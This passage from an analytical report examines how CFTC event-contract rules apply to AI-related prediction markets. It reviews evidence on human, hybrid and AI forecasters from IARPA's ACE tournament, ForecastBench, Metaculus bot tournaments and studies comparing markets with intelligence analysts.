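For AI contracts, such employment checks may matter more than rules for officials, because the people who know most about a coming model work for the company building it. The ban on officials doesn't cover these employees, but the CFTC's general anti-fraud rule can apply if they trade in breach of a duty to their employer. Regulators should soon find such trades easier to trace. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that the rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities and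 that its new reporting system starts on 29 January 2027.

### Three AI contracts under the test

A small difference in what triggers a contract's payout can change its legal status. The table applies the CFTC's definitions to invented contracts. The CFTC has not ruled on any of them.

| What the contract pays out on | Listed activity involved |
|---|---|
| A model scores above 90% on a named mathematics test | None |
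| An AI program wins a chess tournament | Probably gaming |
| A company releases a named model by 30 June | None |
| A company releases a model without a test that the law requires | Probably unlawful activity |
| A court fines the company for skipping the test | None |
| A politically motivated, AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down a power grid | Terrorism, unlawful activity |
| Criminals use AI to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom | Unlawful activity |
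| A federal agency orders emergency measures against cyberattacks | None |

The benchmark contract should fall outside the public-interest test. The CFTC defines gaming as an activity that people typically do for recreation or to entertain others, and that has rules and a measurable outcome that depends on luck, skill or athletic ability. A mathematics test for AI models has rules and a measurable outcome, but companies do not run it for recreation or to entertain others.

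The exchange would still have to certify that the contract is hard to manipulate, which may be difficult. A company could train a model on the test questions or hold back a good result until after the deadline, and its staff would see the score before anyone else. The CFTC accepted the film contracts of 2010 partly because an independent firm would collect the revenue figures, and the exchange's rules barred studio employees who compiled those figures from trading. An exchange could similarly rely only on scores from an independent tester and bar both the tester's staff and the company's from trading.

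A contract on a model's release date also involves no listed activity, but it is harder to protect from manipulation. A few executives choose the date and can change it overnight, and no independent body can measure their decision. Moving a launch from 30 June to 1 July might make almost no difference to the company but decide every contract on the question. The exchange could bar the company's employees from trading, but not everyone they talk to. It would also need to define "release", since companies often give a model to selected customers before the general public.

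The cyberattack contract would clearly be subject to the public-interest test. One of the CFTC's examples of a contract involving terrorism is a contract on whether a state-sponsored or politically motivated cyberattack will shut down electricity transmission in New York for more than 24 hours. The use of AI in the attack would make no difference. Because the contract would settle directly on an act of terrorism, the CFTC would almost certainly block it.

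An attack for ransom is less clear-cut, because it is a crime but, without a political motive, probably not terrorism. The CFTC's warning about "the overwhelming majority" of cases therefore does not cover it. A hospital or an insurer might have a good reason to buy the contract as protection against a loss. But the attackers could buy it too, security firms would have confidential information, and victims often hide what happened. Settling the contract would also mean establishing that the attackers used AI, which may be impossible from outside. The CFTC would probably block this contract as well, though it would have to explain why.

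An exchange could avoid the problem by listing a contract on a related event, such as whether a federal agency will order emergency measures. In June, the CFTC gave a similar example, a contract on whether airports will introduce stricter security screening, and concluded that it does not involve terrorism. But an agency might issue the order because of a false alarm, or fail to issue it after a real attack, so the contract's price would be only a rough guide to the chance of an attack.

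### What the restrictions cost policymakers

All these rules depend on money changing hands. Nobody pays or receives anything of value in a play-money market or an unpaid prediction poll, so neither involves swaps, or gambling under a definition like New Hampshire's. A government can therefore ask its staff or the public about the cyberattack directly, as long as they do not stake money. Cash prizes for accuracy are probably acceptable if entry is free, because the forecasters risk nothing.

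Critics of restriction argue that each blocked contract deprives officials of a probability estimate, and that unpaid forecasts are a poor substitute because money attracts knowledgeable people and makes them careful. The CFTC also counts the loss of information as a drawback of blocking a contract. It cites Federal Reserve research on Kalshi, which found that contract prices may reflect the range of plausible economic outcomes better than surveys or traditional financial products do.

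Sceptics can reply that most people who use these markets are betting on sport, which doesn't help anyone regulate AI. Total trading on registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC. Gayed, citing the final rule, puts trading in sports contracts at about $6 billion in December 2025 alone, across 1.55 million customer accounts. If the two figures measure volume in the same way, sports trading in that month equalled nearly a quarter of all trading in the year. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations*, the June proposal would generally permit contracts that include ones on final scores, point differentials and individual players' performance.

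The industry's growth is not evidence of its value to policymakers, as sceptics say, but a high share of sports trading does not make prices in other markets worse. A small market on interest rates can be informative even if a football market is much larger, provided enough of the traders in the small market know something about interest rates.

The case against restricting event contracts also looks weak for AI, because the law blocks few of the contracts a policymaker would want. Contracts on benchmarks, release dates, new laws and court rulings are possible under the December rule. The contracts it would probably block are about attacks, but few honest traders have special knowledge of those, and an agency can still run an unpaid poll on them. The limits on who can trade may do more harm. An AI company's employees know far more than outsiders about when its next model will be ready, so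 excluding them makes the market fairer but removes the traders with the most useful information.

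## Controlled tests of human, hybrid and AI forecasters

Unpaid forecasting avoids most of the legal and political trouble that money brings, but this matters only if the forecasts are accurate. The best evidence on what makes them accurate comes from experiments that randomly assign forecasters to treatments such as training. If the trained group forecasts better, the training is probably the reason, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Most of these experiments took place in ACE, IARPA's forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Since 2024, researchers have also compared AI systems with top human forecasters, under looser controls.

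### The ACE tournament

IARPA hired five lead contractors: Applied Research Associates, Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group, George Mason University and the University of California, Berkeley. Each led a research team that recruited its own forecasters. The Berkeley team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others.

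All the teams answered the same questions, about 100 a year. The call for proposals, IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), specified a mix of political, military, economic, scientific and social events that would resolve in one month to more than a year. Its sample questions included whether a country would default on its debt in 2011 and how many mobile phones would be in use worldwide by the end of that year. IARPA planned to add conditional questions in the second year, such as how fast the eurozone would grow if that country defaulted.

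Each team had to beat a control forecast, the plain average of forecasts from a separate group that the government's testers recruited. IARPA chose this average because earlier research had found it hard to beat. The target was an error 20% below the control's in the first year, 35% below in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. If the control's Brier score was 0.20, for example, a 50% improvement meant a score of 0.10. Teams could not pay people for accuracy, so they offered rewards like certificates, medals and pins.

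According to Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, the Good Judgment Project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also beat its university rivals by 30% to 70%, and IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. These results don't show why the project won, because its forecasters were different people from the control group's, and it also trained them, put many of them in teams and combined their answers with a better formula. The project's internal experiments separate the effects of some of these differences.

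### Training, teams and top performers

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Baron and colleagues, 2014) describes the main experiment. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in a team that shared information and argued online.

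The probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that the training lowered Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. This is a small gain, but the training took less than an hour.

Working in teams helped more. Tetlock reports that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year, although the researchers had worried that team members would just agree with each other.

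A companion paper, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* by Mellers, Stone, Atanasov and colleagues (2015), reports on 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. Accurate forecasters tended to stay accurate. They scored higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness, spent longer on questions and updated their forecasts more often. These are correlations, so they do not show that telling forecasters to update more often would make them more accurate.

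After the first year, the project put roughly the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in five elite teams of 12. Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, found that as a group they held their lead for two more years, even though some must have reached the top by luck and should then have slipped back towards the average. By Tetlock's figures, about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have stayed.

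Tetlock also says that people who joined an elite team became about 50% more accurate. This figure is harder to interpret because the project chose these people for their ability and did not put an equally able group in ordinary teams for comparison. Better teammates, the title of superforecaster and an extra year of practice could all have contributed.

| Treatment | Random assignment | Reported improvement |
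|---|---|---|
| Under an hour of training | Yes | 6–11% |
| Working in a team | Yes | About 23% |
| Moving top performers to elite teams | No | About 50% |

An agency copying the project could train its staff in a morning. Finding superforecasters would take longer, because the agency would need many volunteers and perhaps a year of their forecasts on questions that resolve.

### How the project combined forecasts

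The project used a formula to combine its forecasters' predictions and submitted the result. The formula took a weighted average, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then pushed that average away from 50%, a step called extremizing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people forecast whether a government will fall this year.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Weight for record | Weight for recency | Combined weight |
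|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Carla has as good a record as Ana, but her forecast is a month old, so it counts for half as much. The plain average is about 67%. The weighted average is (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.5) / 4, or 70%.

The extremizing formula turns an average p into

p* = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number above 1. With a = 2, the average of 0.7 becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. In terms of odds, the formula has squared 7 to 3 to get 49 to 9. An average of 30% would fall to about 16%, and 50% would stay where it was.

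Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons for moving an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The first is that random errors pull an average towards the middle, since someone who should say 98% can err by only two points upwards but by far more downwards. The second is that each person knows they are missing information and hedges accordingly. If Ana has noticed that the government's coalition partner is wavering, and Ben has noticed that its budget is in trouble, each might reasonably put the chance of the government falling at 70%, but someone who knew both facts would go higher.

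The second justification depends on people knowing different things. If Ana and Ben had both read the same newspaper article, their agreement would add nothing and 70% would be about right. Extremizing should therefore help less with a team that has already pooled what it knows. It can also make forecasts worse. In the example, moving from 70% to 84% improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above about 77%. Operators have to choose the value of a by checking what would have worked on many past questions similar to the new ones.

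### Markets against polls

The project also tested whether people forecast better by trading or by stating probabilities. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober, Stone and colleagues, 2017) reports on more than 2,400 people who forecast 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned them to a prediction market, which ranked them by earnings, or to a prediction poll, which ranked them by Brier score. Some poll participants worked alone and others in teams.

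The market's prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts in both seasons, which supports the usual argument that markets give more influence to people who know more. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records, then extremized the result by moving the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The team polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, when an official would most want a warning.

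Two later studies found a smaller gap between markets and polls. In *Are Markets More Accurate than Polls?* (Dana, Atanasov, Tetlock and Mellers, 2019), traders had to state a probability before each trade. Their combined probabilities were at least as accurate as the market's prices, and using both was more accurate than using prices alone, so the traders evidently knew things that their trades did not reveal. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock, 2024) again compared a market with team polls, using both large ordinary crowds and small elite ones. The two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the small elite crowds were more accurate than the large ones with either method.

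A government's choice of forecasters therefore seems to matter more than its choice between a market and a poll. However, these experiments did not test markets with large cash stakes, which might attract better-informed traders.

### Joining people with statistical models

After ACE, IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested whether computers could improve on a good human crowd. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* describes teams that would combine human judgements with news reports, social media and financial indicators. IARPA planned to make the questions more specific about time and place and to release them twice as often.

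One of the systems, SAGE, could show forecasters historical data, such as past oil prices, and a statistical model's forecast before asking for their own. It then combined the human and machine forecasts, weighting both by skill. Benjamin, Morstatter, Abbas and colleagues tested SAGE with 1,085 users on 398 questions over eight months (*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, 2023). SAGE was more accurate than a human-only baseline, and skilled forecasters who saw the machine's forecasts did better than those who saw only the historical data.

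IARPA reports that the programme as a whole improved accuracy by 10% over human-only forecasting. The Good Judgment Project's 60% gain was measured against an easier baseline, a plain average, while the hybrid systems were compared with what IARPA called the state of the art. IARPA's public Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge ran alongside the programme. In *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said entrants would get the same questions and the same stream of human forecasts as the research teams, and could win prizes for forecasts that were both accurate and early.

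The statistical models of that time needed a series of past data, which exists for questions such as next quarter's oil price or scores on an established AI test. They could contribute little to questions without one, such as whether a minister will resign over an AI scandal, so people had to do the forecasting.

### AI systems against superforecasters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, removed that limit because they can read the news and answer almost any question in words. The main test of their forecasting is ForecastBench, which is run continuously by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock co-founded. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that nobody knows the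 answers when the models make their forecasts, so the models cannot have learned them in training.

Some claims that AI matches human forecasters rest on weaker tests. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its AI system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench questions, but those questions had already resolved when the system was tested. The developers therefore had to keep later news out of the system's searches, and even a few leaks can make the system look more accurate than it is.

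On live questions, the models still trailed superforecasters, but the gap was narrowing. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's update some months later, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017. It extrapolated from the models' improvement of about 0.015 a year that they would draw level in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

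AI systems likely matched superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named a system from Cassi AI the best, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters it and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

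The institute tested whether luck could explain the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a small lead for either side. The p-values for the xAI and Google entries, between 0.14 and 0.16, give more reason to suspect a human lead.

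The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. They come from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data. No current AI system has answered those questions live, so the institute adjusts the scores for how hard each set of questions was. In *Not So Fast*, the company Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but experiments in the Good Judgment Project, from which the company grew, support the objection, since teams beat individuals by a wide margin. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

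### Whether the models copy market prices

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A model could do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Dominus calculated what a pure copier would score. ForecastBench's index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets 50. The market-question scores in August 2026 were as follows.

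| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Simple models that were not given the market price were barely better than a coin toss, and those that were given it did worse than if they had just repeated it. Of 527 entries that had answered enough questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. This comparison puts the entries at a slight disadvantage, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price they saw. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

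Cassi and the superforecasters are the exceptions. Each beat the market by a margin that would be unlikely to arise by luck if Dominus had tested only that forecaster, though neither margin stands out among 527 tests. Copying market prices is therefore a good explanation for many of the middling entries but not for Cassi's score. The superforecasters also saw and used these prices, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

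A June 2026 preprint from a little-known group, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, is more pessimistic. It found that leading models added almost no information to the market price in 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that newer models did no better. It also found that superforecasters added much more, but it had only one round of human forecasts.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system matched the market, and according to its written reasoning for one meeting, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters do better, citing a September 2025 rate cut to which they gave a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. But their advantage on that question was tiny, a Brier score of 0 against about 0.006, and a forecaster who keeps giving 100% forecasts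 will eventually be wrong and score very badly.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct comparison. In its tournaments, AI bots and a team of ten professionals answer the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus picks the professionals for their records on the site, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus first ranks the bots on other questions, then takes the median forecast of the ten best, or an average when the answer is a number.

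It scores the bot team against the human professionals as 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans assigned to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie. If the bots assigned it 60% and the humans 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Clear human win |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
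| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In May 2026, Metaculus still reported that the professionals had won every comparison, and *FutureEval* (2026) repeats this finding, but the latest of those comparisons was then about a year old. The spring tournament, which Metaculus wrote up in September as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, covered 99 shared questions. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so it included a modest win for either side.

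*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports that the professionals were ahead by only 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, compared with nine in the spring.

The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. He cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which bots compete with anyone who enters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville counted five AI systems, including the leader, among the top ten in the summer cup on 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches and stops short of calling the machines equal.

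The evidence seems to justify saying that AI equals top human forecasters on short-term questions of this kind, but not yet that it beats them. Good Judgment would dispute even that AI equals them. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, it argues that Metaculus's professionals are not superforecasters and that only a contest on the same questions, at the same time and with the same information could resolve the dispute. However, the professionals in these tournaments could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which the superforecasters on ForecastBench mostly did not do.

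### Using these methods on AI policy

The techniques from ACE should carry over best to AI questions that resemble ACE's own. For example, whether a parliament will pass an AI law within nine months is a political question with plenty of precedents, and there is no obvious reason why training, teams or weighting forecasters by their record would stop working because the law is about AI. It is less clear that these techniques would help predict whether models will be able to run a cyberattack without human help in four years, because that question has few precedents and nobody in these experiments waited that long for an answer.

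Extremizing is riskier for the same reason. Operators set its strength using past questions, few of which are about dangerous AI abilities. If the experts have all read the same few company announcements, they have little separate knowledge to justify the more confident forecast that the formula will produce.

For AI forecasters, the missing market price may be a bigger problem. An agency with a specialised question, such as one about a proposed licensing rule, will usually have no price to show the model. ForecastBench's simple models performed far worse without one. The better systems search for evidence themselves, so they would probably do much better than the simple models, but their scores on questions with prices could still overstate how useful they will be to the agency.

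Policymakers also want conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious accident with and without a rule. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. People at the institute thought the systems had improved since, but not to the level of superforecasters. Even good conditional forecasts would combine the effect of a rule with the effects of whatever led to its passage.

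One possible remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for every combination of the background conditions that matter. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, more than any human team would be willing to work through. A machine could do it, but no studies have yet tested how well this works. The institute is trying the idea on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

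The low cost of AI forecasts makes such schemes conceivable. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The most successful bot makers in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question. At that rate, forecasting all 1,024 combinations would cost roughly $1,400. An agency could also have AI repeat hundreds of ordinary forecasts every morning and ask people to review the ones that had changed.

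Producing many forecasts at low cost does not make them independent, and averaging helps less when forecasters make the same errors. If n forecasters have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, averaging leaves a fraction r + (1 − r)/n of the original error variance. With ten forecasters, 28% of the variance remains if the correlation is 0.2, and 82% remains if it is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, no number of additional forecasters can reduce it below 80%.

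Nobody has published that correlation for AI forecasters on policy questions, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring tournament, the ten most successful outside developers who replied had all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine had used GPT-5.4. A weakness in that model could affect nearly all of their bots. Using more bots did not help either. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten, although Metaculus's spring results suggest that this was mostly because the extra bots were weaker.

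An agency could combine models from several companies. One of the better bots includes xAI's Grok because its errors differ from those of the other models. The agency could also keep people in the crowd, though this would help less if they made the same mistakes as the models, as they sometimes have on AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI went on to solve one.

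## Crowd forecasts compared with intelligence analysts

The ACE experiments compared volunteers with other volunteers, but a government considering a crowd also needs to know whether the crowd would forecast better than its own analysts. Evidence on this is scarce, partly because the US intelligence community does not systematically assess the accuracy of its estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. The existing comparisons also lack random assignment. The crowds and the analysts had different information and gave their answers in different forms, and those answers were often combined by different formulas, so a gap in accuracy could have several causes.

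### The market on the classified network

In 2010, IARPA and another office under the Director of National Intelligence launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) on the government's classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that it used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. By the time its funding ran out in 2020, it had collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, an average of 44 each. Participation varied widely, and *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) reports several hundred frequent users.

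With so few regular traders, someone who wanted to buy might find nobody willing to sell. The ICPM avoided this problem with the logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula devised by Hanson that acts as an automatic trading partner. If traders have bought y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, the price of a "yes" share is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where the operator chooses b. The price starts at 50%. If b is 100, a trader has to buy about 85 "yes" shares, at a total cost of 51 points, to raise it to 70%. If b is 10, the same move costs only 5 points. A low value lets a few traders move the price to where they think it should be, but it also lets one careless trader push it a long way.

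*Crowd Prediction Systems* compares this formula with ordinary trading, in which buyers and sellers wait for a match. Across 147 questions and more than 1,300 forecasters, the formula produced more accurate prices, especially when a question was new or had few traders. The ICPM's design was therefore sensible for a small market, although its prices could not reflect the knowledge of people who never traded.

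### Turning intelligence reports into numbers

Stastny and Lehner compared the market with the reports that analysts write in practice, which express likelihood in words. They used 41 reports from October 2012 to May 2014, covering more than 30 regions. Each report gave the consensus view of leading experts from several agencies.

The researchers turned 99 forecasts from these reports into questions. In their fictional example, a report warns that Country X will be at greater risk of widespread violence because one group might confront another's militia. A precise question based on this would be whether fighting between the groups will kill at least 100 people within a week, before 1 January 2014. The researchers wrote 71 questions of this kind and kept the other 28 close to the reports' vague wording, such as whether the first group would "seek to confront" the militia. The market's administrators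 posted all 99 for trading and later judged the outcomes.

Five experienced analysts who did not use the market then read the reports. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities in this order:

- their own forecast before reading the report
- the probability that the report implied
- the probability that the report implied in light of later events
- their own forecast after reading

The readers had other work, so most questions had only two or three readers and 16 had just one. Stastny and Lehner compared each reader's answer with the market price on the same day.

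| Forecast | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.302 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.371 |
| Reports, allowing for later events | 0.394 |
| Reports as written | 0.416 |

The market was closer to the truth than the reports by 0.114 on average. Its lead was slightly larger on the vague questions (0.127) than on the precise ones (0.107), even though the precise questions could have been unfair to the reports. For example, a report that predicts fighting may be right even if fewer than 100 people die.

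Another possible explanation is that traders had fresher news. The questions went on the market between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. If news explained the market's lead, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank, from 0.170 on questions posted within 35 days to 0.017 on those posted after more than 50. This counts against the explanation. Nobody knows why the lead shrank, but the delays were not random, so the questions posted late may have been different. In a more direct check using the readers' estimates, allowing for later events closed only about a fifth of the gap.

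Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated.

| Forecast probability | Reports: questions | Reports: share that happened | Market: questions | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

The market and the reports both mostly overestimated the chance that events would happen. Stastny and Lehner measured calibration as the average squared gap between the forecasts and the actual frequencies, so 0 is perfect. The market scored 0.047 and the reports 0.097, while four earlier studies of expert forecasts had found values between 0.014 and 0.025.

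The table also implies that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Giving every event an 18% chance would have produced a mean absolute error of about 0.30, the same as the market's, so beating the reports was evidently not a very demanding test. However, nobody could have known the 18% figure in advance, and the market did sort events well at the extremes. All six events it put above 80% happened, but only one of the 33 it put below 20% did.

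The readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, the probabilities they inferred differed by 50 percentage points or more. That is like one reader concluding that a report gives a coup a 20% chance and another concluding 70%. The readers were experienced analysts, so a busy minister would probably not interpret the reports any better.

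### How much of the result survives criticism

The psychologist David Mandel objected in *Too soon to tell* (2019) that the study did not really measure the reports. He thought it implausible that readers could write down their own forecast and then ignore it while interpreting a report. Readers' own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they inferred from the reports. Across the five readers, those who forecast better themselves also inferred more accurate probabilities, with a correlation of 0.98.

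In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that any two sensible forecasts of the same events will be correlated. If someone guesses Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies a weather site's forecast, the two lists will be similar because summer is hotter than winter, even if the copying is accurate. To isolate the bias, they correlated each reader's own forecasts with that reader's inferences (0.43) and with other readers' inferences (0.26). The squares of these correlations differ by about 0.12, which fits their rough estimate that bias accounts for 12% of the variation in readers' inferences.

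The reply seems right that Mandel's correlations exaggerate the bias, though five readers are too few for a precise estimate. The readers' own first forecasts were also more accurate than their inferences from the reports, so if their opinions influenced those inferences, the reports should have looked better as a result. This bias therefore probably does not explain the market's lead.

Mandel's stronger point is that guessing a single number from pages of prose adds random error, which counts against a report however good the thinking behind it was. Lehner and Stastny answer that they were judging the reports as readers understood them, and that an author who writes "fair chance" may have had no number in mind. An official who has to act on a report needs it to be accurate as readers understand it, but that accuracy doesn't measure how well the authors would have done if asked for a number.

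Mandel also calculated Brier scores that the original paper had left out. They treat each reader's answer separately.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Reports, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
| Reports as written | 0.252 |

Measured by Brier score, individual readers forecast about as accurately as the whole market before reading the report. After reading it, they were more accurate than the market, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Measured by absolute error, the market was more accurate than the readers' first forecasts, but the Brier score is fairer here because absolute error can reward exaggerated forecasts.

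The critique's most serious objection is that the study doesn't show a crowd was necessary. The market gave better probabilities than readers could extract from the reports, but asking one competent analyst for a number might have achieved much the same. The market's users also had the advantages of choosing which questions to answer and when, and of finding out how accurate they had been, whereas analysts who write reports usually work on assigned topics to a deadline.

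The reports were still of some use. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecast away from the probability they thought the report implied, and 32 of those forecasts became more accurate. One reader started at 60%, judged that the report implied 75%, and came down to 25%. Presumably the report's explanation of what was driving events was more useful than its conclusion. An agency could therefore keep its written analysis and get its probabilities some other way.

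### The claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%

A much bolder claim has spread more widely than either side of this argument. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021) stated that superforecasters had beaten US intelligence analysts by more than 30% on the same questions, even though the analysts could see secret material. The source usually cited is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues, which does not show this.

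Goldstein's team compared the ICPM with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method scored 34.7% better, with an average daily Brier score of about 0.15 against 0.23. That method, "All Surveys Logit", weighted and extremized poll forecasts from superforecasters and a much larger number of ordinary participants. The paper had no separate result for superforecasters.

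The research consultancy Arb reviewed the paper in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) and noted that the project's forecasters beat the analysts under some methods of combining their forecasts but not all.

| How the project combined its forecasts | Result against the ICPM |
|---|---|
| Best weighted and extremized poll | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
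| Plain average | Notably worse |

The outsiders and the analysts were about equally accurate when both used a market, so much of the 34.7% gap may come from the formula. The researchers also chose the winning formula after seeing the results, although they reported that several others came within 2% of it. Goldstein's team could not test whether the outsiders themselves were better because it had no poll of the analysts to which it could apply the same formula.

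The ICPM was also a thin market, because only people with security clearances could use it. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, argued in the discussion below Arb's review that classified markets will always have trouble attracting enough traders. Ruhl also doubted that the ICPM captured expert opinion, since a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble as a break from work. Some analysts may have trusted secret information too much because it was secret. The project also gave its forecasters gift cards, which may have kept them forecasting.

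The 30% figure is older than the paper. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted messages. Fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed by then, so the number may have come from an earlier year. Tetlock has described the result more carefully, as two comparisons that are easy to confuse. In an interview that AI Impacts quotes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, he said that the project as a whole beat the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, and that superforecasters were beating the project's own market by about the same margin.

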